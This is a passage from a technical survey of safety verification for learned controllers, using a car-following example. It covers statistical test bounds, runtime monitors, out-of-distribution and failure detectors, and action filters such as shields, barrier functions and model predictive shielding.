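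Gross contrasts these exact probabilities with the usual statistical estimates from patient data, which vary from sample to sample. But the model's transition probabilities also come from patient data, so their errors carry over to the exact calculation. In the car example, if the brakes still ignore 1% of commands but always three in a row, the true collision probability is about 1.4%, 180 times the calculated 0.0077%. The supermartingale bounds for random dynamics also depend on an accurate model of the randomness.

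### What clean test runs can show

Sampling requires only a way to run the system, not equations describing it. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is close to 3/n because ln 20 is about 3. After 1,000 runs without a failure, as in the Car2D task, the bound is 0.3% per run. One failure among the 1,000 would raise it to about 0.47%.

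The car with unreliable brakes has a 93% chance of passing 1,000 runs. The resulting 0.3% bound on its failure rate is correct but about 40 times the true rate. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need 30,000 clean runs, and this car would have only a 10% chance of producing them, even though its true rate is below that limit. A tester usually needs either a system whose failure rate is well below the bound, or many more runs and a formula that allows for some failures.

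The bound also applies only to a single run. At a failure rate of 0.3% per approach, the chance of at least one collision in 100 approaches is 26%.

Testing becomes impractical for bounding the probability of very rare failures. Showing that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 1,000 cars driving day and night for about 340 years. Simulation is faster, but it bounds only the failure rate in the simulator.

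### Bounding the next error

*Conformal prediction* uses recorded errors to bound the next one, which can help with a policy that relies on a camera. Suppose engineers compare the camera's estimate of the gap with an accurate laser measurement on 999 drives and note the largest overestimate in each. When they sort these from smallest to largest, the 990th is 0.8 m. If the next drive takes place under the same conditions, its largest overestimate is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it is at most 0.8 m with probability at least 99%.

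The car can then subtract 0.8 m from every camera estimate. To coast for a tenth of a second at 10 m/s, it needs a real gap of more than 11 m, so it must require an estimate of more than 11.8 m. If its speed measurement is accurate, the proof about real gaps applies on at least 99% of drives. The engineers need one number per drive because, at ten readings per second, a 99% bound on single readings could fail at least once in most drives.

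The 99% is an average over all conditions. If 5% of drives take place at night, the bound could fail on a fifth of them and still hold on 99% of drives overall. The 99% is also an average over the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Using the largest of the 999 errors as the bound would reduce the average chance of failure to 0.1%, but an unlucky set of 999 drives can leave a higher chance. The 0.1% therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.3% limit that the 3/n formula gives after 1,000 clean runs, which holds for all but the unluckiest 5% of sets.

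### Sampling inside a network verifier

Samples can also speed up the verification of single decisions. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN first need a range for the input to each neuron, and loose ranges make the final bound loose. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) presents PT-LiRPA, which estimates these ranges by running the network on random inputs from the region. It takes the smallest and largest values seen at each neuron, adds a safety allowance, and passes the narrower ranges to the verifier.

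With 350,000 samples and at least 99% confidence, adding PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN settled several questions that α,β-CROWN could not settle alone in the time allowed. On 24 questions about an image classifier, the number left open fell from six to zero and the total time fell from 1,430 to 426 seconds. On 45 ACAS Xu questions, both versions gave the same answers, and adding PT-LiRPA cut the time from 26 to 16 seconds. A policy that reads only a few measurements, as ACAS Xu does, therefore gains too little speed to justify giving up a proof.

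The confidence level depends on how the allowance is calculated. Without the allowance, n samples show only that values across most of the region fall within the observed range, and the fraction outside shrinks roughly as 3/n. To cover the whole region, PT-LiRPA extrapolates from the most extreme samples, under the assumption that they follow a standard statistical pattern. If a neuron switches on in only one ten-millionth of the region, 350,000 samples miss that part 97% of the time, leaving no active values to extrapolate from. In the paper's small worked example, one sampled range ended at 18.83 even with its allowance, while the true maximum was 18.89. The final bound was still correct because the linear approximation added further slack.

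### Training until the tests pass

Statistical tests can also guide training. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) first trains a policy on a small set of scenarios by changing its weights at random and moving them toward the changes that work best. It then tests the policy on fresh random scenarios, adds any failures to the training set, and resumes training. A policy that passes the test receives a certificate, with 99% confidence, that it breaks a safety rule or earns less than a stated reward in at most 1% of scenarios.

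Passing the safety test requires well over 1,000 consecutive runs without a failure. SMC-ES produced policies that passed for every simulated robot tested, including a humanoid that must not fall over. Of 25 publicly available policies trained with ordinary methods, 19 failed the same test. Producing the humanoid's policy took SMC-ES 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, while ordinary methods need roughly 5 to 20 hours on one graphics processor.

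A 1% failure rate is still high for many uses, because it gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 runs. The certificate also covers only the simulator, the chosen distribution of starting states and disturbances, and runs of a fixed length.

A follow-up method, Curr-ES, starts from a region in which a simple controller is provably stable under a linear model, then enlarges it step by step, retraining and testing the policy each time. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) reports final regions 6.14 times as large as the provable one for a cart with a pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor drone. These figures differ mostly because the cart has 4 state variables and the drone has 12. In both cases, the region became about 57% longer along each axis on average. The claim for the enlarged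 regions is also weaker than a proof, because the statistical test tolerates failures in up to 1% of scenarios.

### When a bound no longer applies

A sampling bound is weaker for situations that the tests rarely covered. If 1,000 test runs produce no failures, the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If only 10 of those runs took place on wet roads, the bound for wet roads alone is 26%. When the environment changes but no scenario becomes more than 50 times as likely, the overall failure rate can rise at most 50-fold, so the 0.3% bound becomes 15%. Sampling gives no bound on the failure rate in scenarios that never occurred in the tests.

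In Curr-ES, two drone policies from the first stage of training passed the statistical test in one simulator but failed to complete their course in a more detailed one. The final policies, tested over the larger region, completed the course and also flew the real drone. Curcio and colleagues suggest using the size of the verified region to judge whether a policy is ready for deployment. This indicator is plausible, but two systems are too few to establish how well it predicts real flights.

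*Dependent runs.* If a thousand test segments are cut from 20 long drives, segments from the same drive share the same weather, road and driver ahead. If these shared conditions decide whether the segments fail, the test counts as only about 20 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure probability is 14% instead of 0.3%.

Testing several policies and reporting only the best result overstates the evidence that the chosen policy is safe. Suppose 20 policies each fail in 0.3% of runs. Each has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, so if their results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. The developer can correct for this by testing the chosen policy on new runs, or by dividing the 5% error probability among all 20 policies, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.3% to 0.6%.

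SMC-ES also tests policies repeatedly until one passes, which slightly raises the chance of a false certificate here. A policy that fails in 1% of scenarios has only a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 clean runs, so the chance of a false certificate stays below 0.1% even after 20 rounds.

Once retraining changes the network's weights, earlier failure-free runs no longer count as evidence, and neither do earlier proofs about the network. SMC-ES and Curr-ES both restart testing after each round of training. Scenarios used in training cannot serve as fresh tests. In a closed loop, a smaller change can also invalidate earlier results. When the car starts subtracting 0.8 m from its camera estimates, it keeps larger gaps and its camera records different images, so the engineers should repeat the calibration with the correction in place.

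### When statistics are the better evidence

Worst-case proofs are of little use when the worst case is possible but extremely unlikely. If the car's brakes may ignore any command, they may ignore all of them, and then no gap is safe. A prover could assume that the brakes ignore at most two commands per approach. Two ignored commands use up at most 2 m of the 2.5 m margin, so the car is safe under this assumption, but someone still has to justify the limit of two. If the brakes ignore each command independently with probability 1%, they ignore three or more in 0.13% of approaches. The proof covers all other approaches, so the collision risk is at most 0.13% per approach. Analyzing the full Markov chain gives a much lower figure, because in many of these approaches the brakes ignore some of the commands at low speed, which uses up little of the margin.

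A proof can also rest on a model that is too simple. In the drone experiments, the controller with a mathematical guarantee relied on a linear approximation of the dynamics, and it failed when a large fan blew on the real drone. Both statistically tested policies completed the course. These policies had been run thousands of times in simulation with nonlinear dynamics, and they performed better on the real drone, although there were few flights and neither kind of guarantee covered the fan.

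The case for statistical methods is weakest for rare failures with severe consequences. Marzari and colleagues list rare events over long periods as an open problem for verification in general, because worst-case methods tend to either miss or exaggerate them. Plain sampling does no better at a rate of one failure per billion hours, because even a record with no failures is too short to be convincing.

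## Monitoring the assumptions that the proof depends on

A proof covers a real car only while its assumptions hold, and some of them can fail in the middle of a drive. A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks during operation whether a stated condition still holds. To turn a proof into a list of monitors, an engineer goes through its assumptions and works out for each one what the car can measure, which reading would contradict the assumption, and how the car should respond. For the car-following proofs, the list could look like this:

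| Assumption | Measurement | Test | Response if the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics: full braking cuts the closing speed by 5 m/s every second | Speed before and after each braking command | 0.1 s of full braking removes 0.5 m/s, within sensor error | Assume weaker brakes and keep a larger gap |
| Disturbances: the brakes ignore at most two commands per approach | Commands and the braking that follows | Fewer than two ignored commands so far | Brake fully until the gap stops shrinking |
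| Sensor error: the camera overestimates the gap by at most 0.8 m | The same gap, measured by laser | Camera exceeds laser by no more than 0.8 m | Use the smaller value and slow down |
| Timing: decisions are at most 0.1 s apart | A separate clock | The next command arrives in time | A second processor applies the brakes |
| Starting region: the car starts outside the losing set | Gap p and closing speed v | p > v²/(2B) | Do not hand control to the policy |
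| Other agents: the lead car keeps a constant speed | The lead car's speed | Changes are within sensor error | Use a rule that allows for a braking lead car |
| Network: the car runs the verified weights | A hash (digital fingerprint) of the weight file | It matches the hash recorded at verification | Do not start the policy |

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing such assumptions into a contract for each learned component. If an assumption fails, the component should report its status as "unknown" or "degraded" instead of passing on its output as usual.

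The hash is the easiest test, but a match does not show that the car's processor computes exactly the function the verifier analysed. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) narrowed this gap for a robot's controller and monitors by extending the proof down to the executable code. The main remaining assumption was that the physical surroundings behave as modelled, which the monitors check during operation.

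The car can check the hash and the starting region before the policy takes over. It can test the assumptions about its brakes and the lead car only against events that have already happened, so it may detect a violation too late.

### Detecting a wet road in time

Suppose the road becomes wet and full braking cuts the closing speed by only 3 m/s per second, instead of 5. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the distance the car needs rises from 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to 10²/(2 × 3) = 16.7 m. A gap of 12.5 m, which left 2.5 m to spare on the dry road, is now too short to avoid a collision. The network has not changed and the proof is still correct, but the proof assumes stronger braking than the car can achieve on the wet road.

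A monitor that compares commanded with actual braking may not detect the change in time, because the car behaves the same on wet and dry roads until the policy commands more than the 3 m/s² of braking that the wet road allows. If the policy coasts until the gap is 11.4 m and then brakes fully, the closing speed after a tenth of a second is 9.7 m/s instead of the 9.5 m/s expected on a dry road. A good speed sensor can detect that difference, so the alarm comes about 1.4 seconds before the collision. But the car needed to start braking more than 5 m earlier, and it hits the car ahead at 5.6 m/s.

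The car could use indirect evidence, such as a rain sensor, but rain is only a rough guide to grip. It could also brake briefly to test the grip. A tenth of a second of full braking at a gap of 30 m reveals the wet road while there is still plenty of room. Such tests are uncomfortable for passengers, and each result applies only to the stretch of road where the car braked.

Even after the monitor detects the wet road, the policy may still be unsafe to use there. The proof of the control envelope, the rules that list the safe actions in each state, treats the braking power B as a variable, so it also holds for B = 3. But the check of the network used only one value of B, so the car needs another controller on the wet road unless someone has repeated that check for B = 3.

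### Comparing observed and permitted transitions

In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) derive monitors from a proved model instead of writing them by hand. A monitor that checks only the safety requirement raises its alarm when the gap is no longer positive, which is when the cars collide. An alarm raised when the car leaves the invariant is also too late, because the car is then already in the losing set.

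ModelPlex instead compares pairs of successive states. Suppose the sensors read a gap p and a closing speed v, the policy commands a closing acceleration a, and t seconds later the sensors read p⁺ and v⁺. The monitor has to determine whether the model permits any run from the first state to the second. Searching through the model's loops and differential equations would take too long on the road, so the theorem prover KeYmaera X does this work in advance. It reduces the question to arithmetic and proves that a permitted run exists whenever the arithmetic conditions hold. For the car, the conditions are essentially these:

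- The envelope allows action a at gap p and closing speed v.
- 0 ≤ t ≤ T, where T is the longest permitted time between decisions.
- v⁺ = v + at.
- p⁺ = p − vt − at²/2.

During the drive, the monitor only has to insert the measured numbers into its conditions. On the wet road, v is 10, a is −5 and t is 0.1, so v⁺ should be 9.5. The sensors read 9.7, so the third condition fails. The monitor uses the policy's inputs and outputs but not its weights, so it also works for a controller whose internals nobody can inspect, as Prebet and colleagues note.

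Mitsch and Platzer divide the checks among three monitors. The *controller monitor* checks the first condition before the command reaches the brakes, so it can still replace an unsafe command. Teuber and colleagues verified their networks against the same formula. If a network has passed that verification everywhere in the invariant, an alarm from this monitor points to another fault, such as the wrong weights, a rounding error or a state outside the invariant.

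The *model monitor* checks the whole transition after it happens. The *prediction monitor* checks whether a deviation of limited size could take the system out of the invariant before the next decision. Suppose the car may cross a slippery patch where full braking achieves only 3 m/s². At 10 m/s, a tenth of a second on this patch uses up 0.39 m of margin, so the monitor has to intervene while the gap is still more than 10.39 m. This protects the car if it crosses the patch before the next decision. If the whole road is wet, the car loses margin between every two decisions and needs the full 16.7 m to stop.

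#### Sensor error and slow drift

Real measurements never satisfy the model's equations exactly. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) therefore checks whether the equations hold for some possible true values within the sensor error. The controller's action, however, must be safe for every possible true value within that error.

A monitor that compares only successive readings can miss small deviations. Suppose each reading of the lead car's speed can be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s. Two readings of a constant speed can then differ by 0.2 m/s, so the monitor must tolerate a difference that large. At ten readings a second, it might therefore miss the lead car braking at 2 m/s².

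To fix this, the monitor can track the range of true speeds that fit all the readings so far. If the lead car brakes at 1 m/s² and the readings happen to be exact, the third reading after braking begins is 0.3 m/s below the original speed. No constant speed fits both that reading and one taken before braking, so the monitor raises an alarm.

Mitsch and Platzer tested their monitors in simulations with random sensor errors. For a train controller, the monitor raised false alarms on 2% of the steps that fitted the model and missed no violations. For a water tank, it raised false alarms on about 7% of the steps that fitted the model, and 6% of the steps it passed were violations.

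#### What an alarm shows

An alarm from the model monitor shows that the observed transition does not fit the model, so the proof no longer covers this drive. The car may still be safe. For example, a lead car that speeds up violates the constant-speed assumption but makes a collision less likely.

The alarm does not identify the cause either. A closing speed of 9.7 m/s instead of 9.5 could mean a wet road, a faulty sensor or a lead car that has slowed by 0.2 m/s. Measuring the follower's own speed separately would help distinguish these cases. If alarms are frequent, Mitsch and Platzer recommend revising the model. A drive without alarms shows only that the transitions so far fitted the model, and later ones may not, for example if the road becomes wet.

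The response must also work when the assumption has failed. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback controller can keep the system safe after a physical deviation, but their theorem assumes that the fallback takes over at the point where the deviation begins and that the system then follows the model. On the wet road, the monitor reacts only after the first weak braking, and the fallback controller must brake on the same wet surface.

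### Learning what is normal from data

A model monitor requires equations, but engineers often have no suitable ones for a policy that reads camera images or handles objects. They instead train a monitor on recordings of normal operation.

*Detectors of unfamiliar inputs*, or out-of-distribution detectors, score how much the current situation differs from those recordings. Some use only the state. On a wet road, these detect nothing unusual at first, because the gap and closing speed are still ordinary. Others learn to predict the next state from the current state and action, and use the prediction error as their score. They work like the model monitor, but with a learned model instead of the proved one.

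*Ensemble disagreement* measures how much predictions differ among several predictors trained on different samples of the data. The predictions tend to differ most in situations with little training data. If the data include plenty of full braking on dry roads, all the predictors may output a closing speed of 9.5 m/s. Disagreement would then be low even though the predictions are wrong for the wet road.

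*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a reinforcement-learning policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. It introduced nine kinds of fault a third of the way through runs of up to 500 steps, then compared each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a clean run.

| Detector | Chance that a faulty step scores higher than a clean one | Average delay before an alarm |
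|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 87% | 272 steps |
| Statistics over a moving window | 84% | 49 steps |
| Ensemble disagreement | 72% | 132 steps |
| Distance from normal data | 65% | 109 steps |

Guessing would score 50% in the middle column. A run without an alarm is counted as a delay of 334 steps, the longest possible. Prediction error separated faulty from clean steps best but was very slow to raise an alarm, because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score seen in clean validation data. With a threshold low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps, it would also have raised an alarm on 38% of clean ones.

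The dynamics fault that was hardest to detect affected only the main engine, so it appeared only when the policy fired that engine. The best detector for this fault reached 64% and did not raise an alarm in any of the 20 runs. Smaller faults were also harder to detect. When the lander's movements were only slightly distorted, catching 95% of faulty steps meant false alarms on 70% of clean ones, compared with 17% for the strongest distortion.

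In November, a larger test by Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), reported in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. Their own detector had the fewest false alarms. When it caught 95% of faulty steps, it also flagged 13% of clean ones. At ten decisions a second, that averages more than one false alarm per second. A higher threshold would reduce the number, and the monitor would have many chances to detect a lasting fault, but each missed step would leave the car less warning time.

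The usual way of testing such detectors can also make them look better than they are. Eight of the fifteen seemed to find faults in fault-free runs because their scores changed as the run went on, and an evaluation that compares late steps with early ones counts that change as a detection.

### Predicting failure before it happens

Other learned monitors estimate the risk that the task will fail. Conformal prediction, which can bound a camera's next error, can also set the alarm threshold for these monitors. If the threshold is calibrated on the highest risk score from each of 999 safe drives, the chance of a false alarm on the next safe drive is at most 1%, provided conditions stay the same. This guarantee does not bound the number of missed failures, since a score made of random noise would also meet it while missing about 99% of dangerous drives.

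Most recent experiments on failure prediction use robots that learned by imitation, but their monitors face the same closed-loop problem. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared the monitor FIPER with a clock that uses no sensors and raises an alarm when a run has lasted too long. FIPER combines the unfamiliarity of camera images with the uncertainty of the policy's actions. The comparison used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that pass without an alarm. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks. On one of those four, the clock scored 97% and FIPER scored 71%.

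The clock scores well because successful runs end as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed runs often continue until the time limit. In 816 new runs of another policy, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's score from 50% to 96.5%. But the clock never significantly beat FIPER on a measure that rewards early alarms. In a further test of 1,248 runs, adding camera information to robot states and actions improved the ranking of failures above successes by only 0.35 percentage points. A developer who reports high accuracy for a failure monitor should therefore also report a clock's score on the same runs.

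Many alarms also come late. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) measures alarms against the moment when a language model judged that the failure began. In three of four settings, one version of SAFE, an established monitor, raised its alarms after that moment on average, in one case by 27% of the run's length. *ReAP* (2026) reports a trade-off between early warning and accuracy. On one robot policy, a monitor with a longer warning time missed many failures, and on another, the monitors that warned earliest raised many more false alarms. Sentinel, a monitor from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), is designed only to detect failures as they occur. Its two detectors together catch more kinds of failure, but their false alarms can also add up.

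A monitor can adapt to new conditions, within limits. The one in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) keeps learning after deployment. It raised false alarms on 8–9% of successful runs in ordinary tests, but on 19–37% when several conditions changed together. It warned early on 48% of failing runs, compared with 39% for a version that stayed fixed. When it updated its threshold using only successful runs, it caught 94% of failures by the end of the run, compared with 29% when it used every run.

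In that experiment, "early" means before the shortest successful run would have ended. By then, the robot may already be unable to recover, like a car that has entered the losing set.

### A limit that applies to every monitor

Better detectors can reduce these errors, but only as far as the observations allow. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for any program that uses incomplete observations to decide which actions to allow. It also contains a theorem about repeated proposals, which matters for checking individual actions.

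Suppose the gap is 17 m, the closing speed is 10 m/s, and the policy wants to coast for a tenth of a second. Coasting leaves a gap of 16 m. That is enough on a dry road, but on a wet road the car needs more than 16.7 m, so coasting makes a collision unavoidable. The monitor has to decide whether to allow it without knowing for certain which road it is on. Three quantities describe its position:

- α is the risk, on the wet road, that the monitor allows an unsafe action.
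- β is the chance, on the dry road, that the monitor blocks coasting. Its *usefulness* is 1 − β.
- δ measures how well the observations distinguish the two roads. It is the largest difference between the roads in the probability of anything the monitor could observe. It is 0 if every observation is equally likely on both roads, and 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart.

The theorem is that α + β + δ ≥ 1. The proof starts from the dry road, where the monitor allows coasting with probability 1 − β. Its decision depends only on what it observes, so this probability can be at most δ lower on the wet road. Allowing coasting on the wet road is an error, so the probability of that error, α, is at least 1 − β − δ.

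Suppose a poor rain sensor reports rain on 20% of wet roads and 10% of dry ones, so δ is 0.1. If the monitor must allow coasting on at least 90% of dry roads, β is at most 0.1 and α is at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. A monitor that blocks coasting whenever the sensor reports rain reaches exactly this limit. Because α is the error rate on wet roads only, if one in twenty coasting decisions is made on a wet road, the monitor wrongly allows coasting in at least 4% of all coasting decisions.

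More computing power cannot lower the limit, because a larger network still bases its decision on the same observations. The proof covers every algorithm, including randomized ones.

More readings can help if each contains some information about the road. Wan and colleagues show that their upper bound on δ grows with the square root of the number of readings when the signal's noise is normally distributed. If the signal differs between wet and dry roads by a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, δ is at most 0.1 after one reading and at most 0.5 after 25 independent readings. If the signal is the same on both roads, δ stays at zero however many readings the car takes.

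Better sensing changes the observations themselves, and so does testing the brakes. Braking fully for a tenth of a second lowers the closing speed by 0.5 m/s on a dry road and 0.3 m/s on a wet one. If each speed reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, this test gives a δ of about 0.84, and the lower limit on α falls from 0.8 to about 0.06. Braking for two tenths of a second raises δ above 0.99, and the theorem no longer prevents the monitor from being both useful and reliable.

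The car can also operate safely without detecting whether the road is wet. Its designers can rule out wet roads in advance, for example by using the car only in a covered test hall. Otherwise, the monitor can allow only actions that are safe on both wet and dry roads, and hand over to a fallback controller when there are none. At a gap of 17 m, the car would then have to brake at 2 m/s² or more, and at 10 m/s it could coast only if the gap exceeded 17.7 m. On a dry road 11 m would be enough, so the car would have to keep almost 7 m of extra distance even in good weather.

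## Checking each action before it is carried out

An *action filter* checks each proposed action before the command reaches the car's brakes, then admits, changes or rejects it. A monitor that compares commanded with actual braking raises its alarm only after the car has moved. The controller monitor that ModelPlex derives is an action filter, but it needs a proved formula for the safe actions. Engineers can also build filters from a finite model, a barrier function or a simulator.

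### Computing the allowed actions from a game

A *shield* is an action filter built from a formal specification. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their method combines a rule in temporal logic with a finite model of the environment to form a *safety game*. At each turn the controller picks an action and the environment responds in any way the model permits. The controller wins if the play never breaks the rule.

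A coarse model of the car is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the car decides once a second whether to brake fully or coast. The gap is a multiple of 2.5 m from 0 to 40 m, and the closing speed is 0, 5 or 10 m/s. The brakes may ignore one command per approach, in which case the car coasts for that second. Each state also includes whether this fault has happened, so the model has 17 × 3 × 2 = 102 states. The rule is that the gap must stay positive.

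The algorithm starts with every state that has a positive gap. It removes a state if, for each available action, some response of the environment leads out of the set, and it repeats this until it can remove no more. The remaining states form the *winning region*. For example, the algorithm removes the state in which the car has a gap of 20 m at 10 m/s and the fault is still possible. Coasting leaves 10 m, which is too short a distance to stop in. Braking works if the brakes respond, but if they don't, the car is again 10 m away at 10 m/s.

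The shield allows an action if every possible response leads to a state in the winning region:

| Closing speed | Fault still possible? | No safe action | Brake only | Brake or coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | Yes | up to 20 m | 22.5–30 m | from 32.5 m |
| 10 m/s | No | up to 10 m | 12.5–20 m | from 22.5 m |
| 5 m/s | Yes | up to 7.5 m | 10–12.5 m | from 15 m |
| 5 m/s | No | up to 2.5 m | 5–7.5 m | from 10 m |

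Rules can also refer to the past. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Up to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

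A shield can give the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from, or it can check the action the policy proposes and replace it if it is unsafe. In the second arrangement, the policy may also rank several actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one.

The shield's guarantee holds only if its finite model includes everything the environment can do. On a wet road, a second of full braking might lower the closing speed from 10 to 7 m/s, but the coarse model includes only 5 or 10 m/s as possible results. Alshiekh and colleagues count a play as won once the environment does something outside the model, so their shield allows every action from then on. A shield therefore needs a separate monitor that detects when the environment departs from the model and immediately hands control to a fallback controller.

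When the environment is random, a shield can allow actions whose risk is below a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses thresholds of 1% and 0.1% for an agent that crosses slippery ground beside lava. The threshold limits the risk of each decision separately, so the total risk still grows with the number of decisions.

Finite models also grow quickly as variables are added, and Marzari and colleagues observe that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small, discrete domains.

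### Finding the nearest admissible action

A barrier-function filter works with continuous actions. At each decision, it finds the action closest to the proposed one that does not let the barrier function decrease too fast. For the car, the barrier function could be its margin, the gap that would remain after full braking. Finding the action is a small optimisation problem. For many systems, the limit on how fast the function may decrease is linear in the action, which makes the problem a *quadratic program*, a type that standard software solves quickly.

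Suppose the gap is 10.8 m and the closing speed is 10 m/s, so the margin is 0.8 m. If the car brakes at b m/s², the margin shrinks at 10 × (1 − b/5) metres per second. If the margin may shrink by at most five times its current value per second, here 4 m/s, the car must brake at 3 m/s² or more. If the policy proposes to coast, the filter brakes at 3 m/s². If the policy proposes braking at 4 m/s², the filter changes nothing. The limit falls as the margin shrinks, so the car approaches the boundary gradually.

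In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) point out two weaknesses of barrier functions. One is that the theory usually assumes continuous control, but a real car holds each command for a short time. If the filter allows the margin to shrink at up to 12.5 times its current size per second, it would let the car above coast. Holding that command for a tenth of a second would use up 1 m, more than the 0.8 m available.

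The other weakness is that the filter may require more than the actuators can deliver. Suppose the engineer had chosen the gap in metres minus the closing speed in metres per second as the barrier function. With a gap of 10.1 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the function equals 0.1, and with the original factor of five the filter would require braking at 9.5 m/s². The brakes can deliver only 5 m/s², so the optimisation has no solution, although full braking would still avoid a collision.

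### Simulating the fallback before each action

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a filter that checks each action by simulation. The filter computes the state that the action would lead to and simulates the fallback controller from there. It admits the action if the simulated fallback safely reaches a known invariant set within N steps. Otherwise it applies the fallback's action for one step and then considers the policy's next proposal. Model predictive shielding needs neither a finite model nor a barrier function for the whole state space.

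For the car, the fallback is full braking, and the invariant set contains the states with zero closing speed and a positive gap. Suppose the policy starts coasting at a gap of 12.5 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, and decides ten times a second. The filter computes that the next gap would be 11.5 m and that full braking from there would leave 1.5 m, so it allows the action. It also allows the second coasting decision, after which full braking would leave 0.5 m. The third would reduce the gap to 9.5 m, and simulated full braking from there ends in a collision. The filter therefore brakes instead, leaving a gap of 0.5 m.

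The proof is by induction. The base case requires the first state to lie in the invariant set. If the filter admits an action, it has just checked that the fallback can recover from the next state. If it rejects the action, the fallback continues a recovery that an earlier check verified.

Each decision requires up to N simulated steps. If the computer runs out of time, the filter can safely reject the action. A small N is also safe, but it makes the filter too strict. Stopping from 10 m/s takes 20 braking decisions, so a filter that simulates only 15 would never let the car coast at that speed.

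Bastani tested the method on a cart that has to move to the right while balancing a pole, with a policy trained on runs of 200 steps. On runs of that length, the policy was safe without the filter, and adding the filter reduced the distance the cart travelled. On runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the policy visited were safe without the filter, but all of them were safe with it. The fallback needed a trained recovery policy as well as a balancing controller. Without the recovery policy, the filter kept the cart inside the small region where the balancing controller was verified, and the cart hardly moved.

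The guarantee assumes deterministic, exactly known dynamics and accurate perception. Even the cart does not quite meet these conditions, because Bastani computed the verified region from a polynomial approximation of the cart's dynamics.

### What each filter needs, and when no action is left

| Filter | What it needs | Work per decision | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | A rule and a finite model that covers all behaviour | Usually a table lookup | The model is too large to solve or omits something |
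| Barrier function | A valid barrier function and the equations of motion | A small optimisation | No solution, or too long between decisions |
| Model predictive shielding | An accurate simulator and a verified fallback | Up to N simulated steps | The simulator is wrong, or N is too small |

All three can reach a state in which no admissible action remains. A correct shield never leads the car out of the winning region, but the car may start outside it, or the road may become slippery. Two requirements can also conflict. If the car must brake at 4 m/s² to avoid hitting the car ahead and at no more than 3 m/s² to avoid being hit by a lorry behind, no braking rate satisfies both.

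Wan and colleagues treat the fallback as a separate mode that takes over when no action is admissible. This gives the system a defined response, but the fallback may take over too late to prevent a violation.

Many recent filters replace the proved component with a learned one. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses a learned safety score to search for the nearest acceptable action, and a learned fallback when the search fails. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a learned filter reduced a weak robot policy's violations by 63.6%. More than a third of the violations remained, so a learned filter needs its own verification before it can support a proof.

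### Running the shield only where the proof failed

A shield has nothing to correct in parts of the input space where a verifier has already proved that the policy acts safely. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses this to save computing time.

Researchers trained more than 250 policies for each of two navigation tasks. The five best policies for the first task, Particle World, had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. A shield prevented the collisions. It overrode only 5–11% of actions, but it had to check every decision, and episodes took 31 to 40 times as long.

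The improved method has five steps:

1. A sampling algorithm divides the input space into regions that appear safe and regions that do not.
2. The verifier Marabou checks each region that appears safe, and the method reclassifies any region with a counterexample as unsafe.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
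4. A solver can then simplify the description of these regions.
5. During operation, the shield runs only when the current input lies in one of them.

| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Episode time with the shield always on | 31–40× | 4.4–4.8× |
| Decisions on which the guided shield runs | 29–45% | 1–62% |
| Episode time with the guided shield | 13–22× | 1.5–3.6× |
| Time saved | 41–65% | 21–71% |

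The times are multiples of the running time without a shield. Despite the savings, a system that runs 13 times slower may still be too slow for a robot. Corsi and colleagues also skipped the Marabou check for Mapless Navigation, so the results for that task have only a probabilistic guarantee. They left the fourth step out of the timed runs because it made the runs slightly slower.

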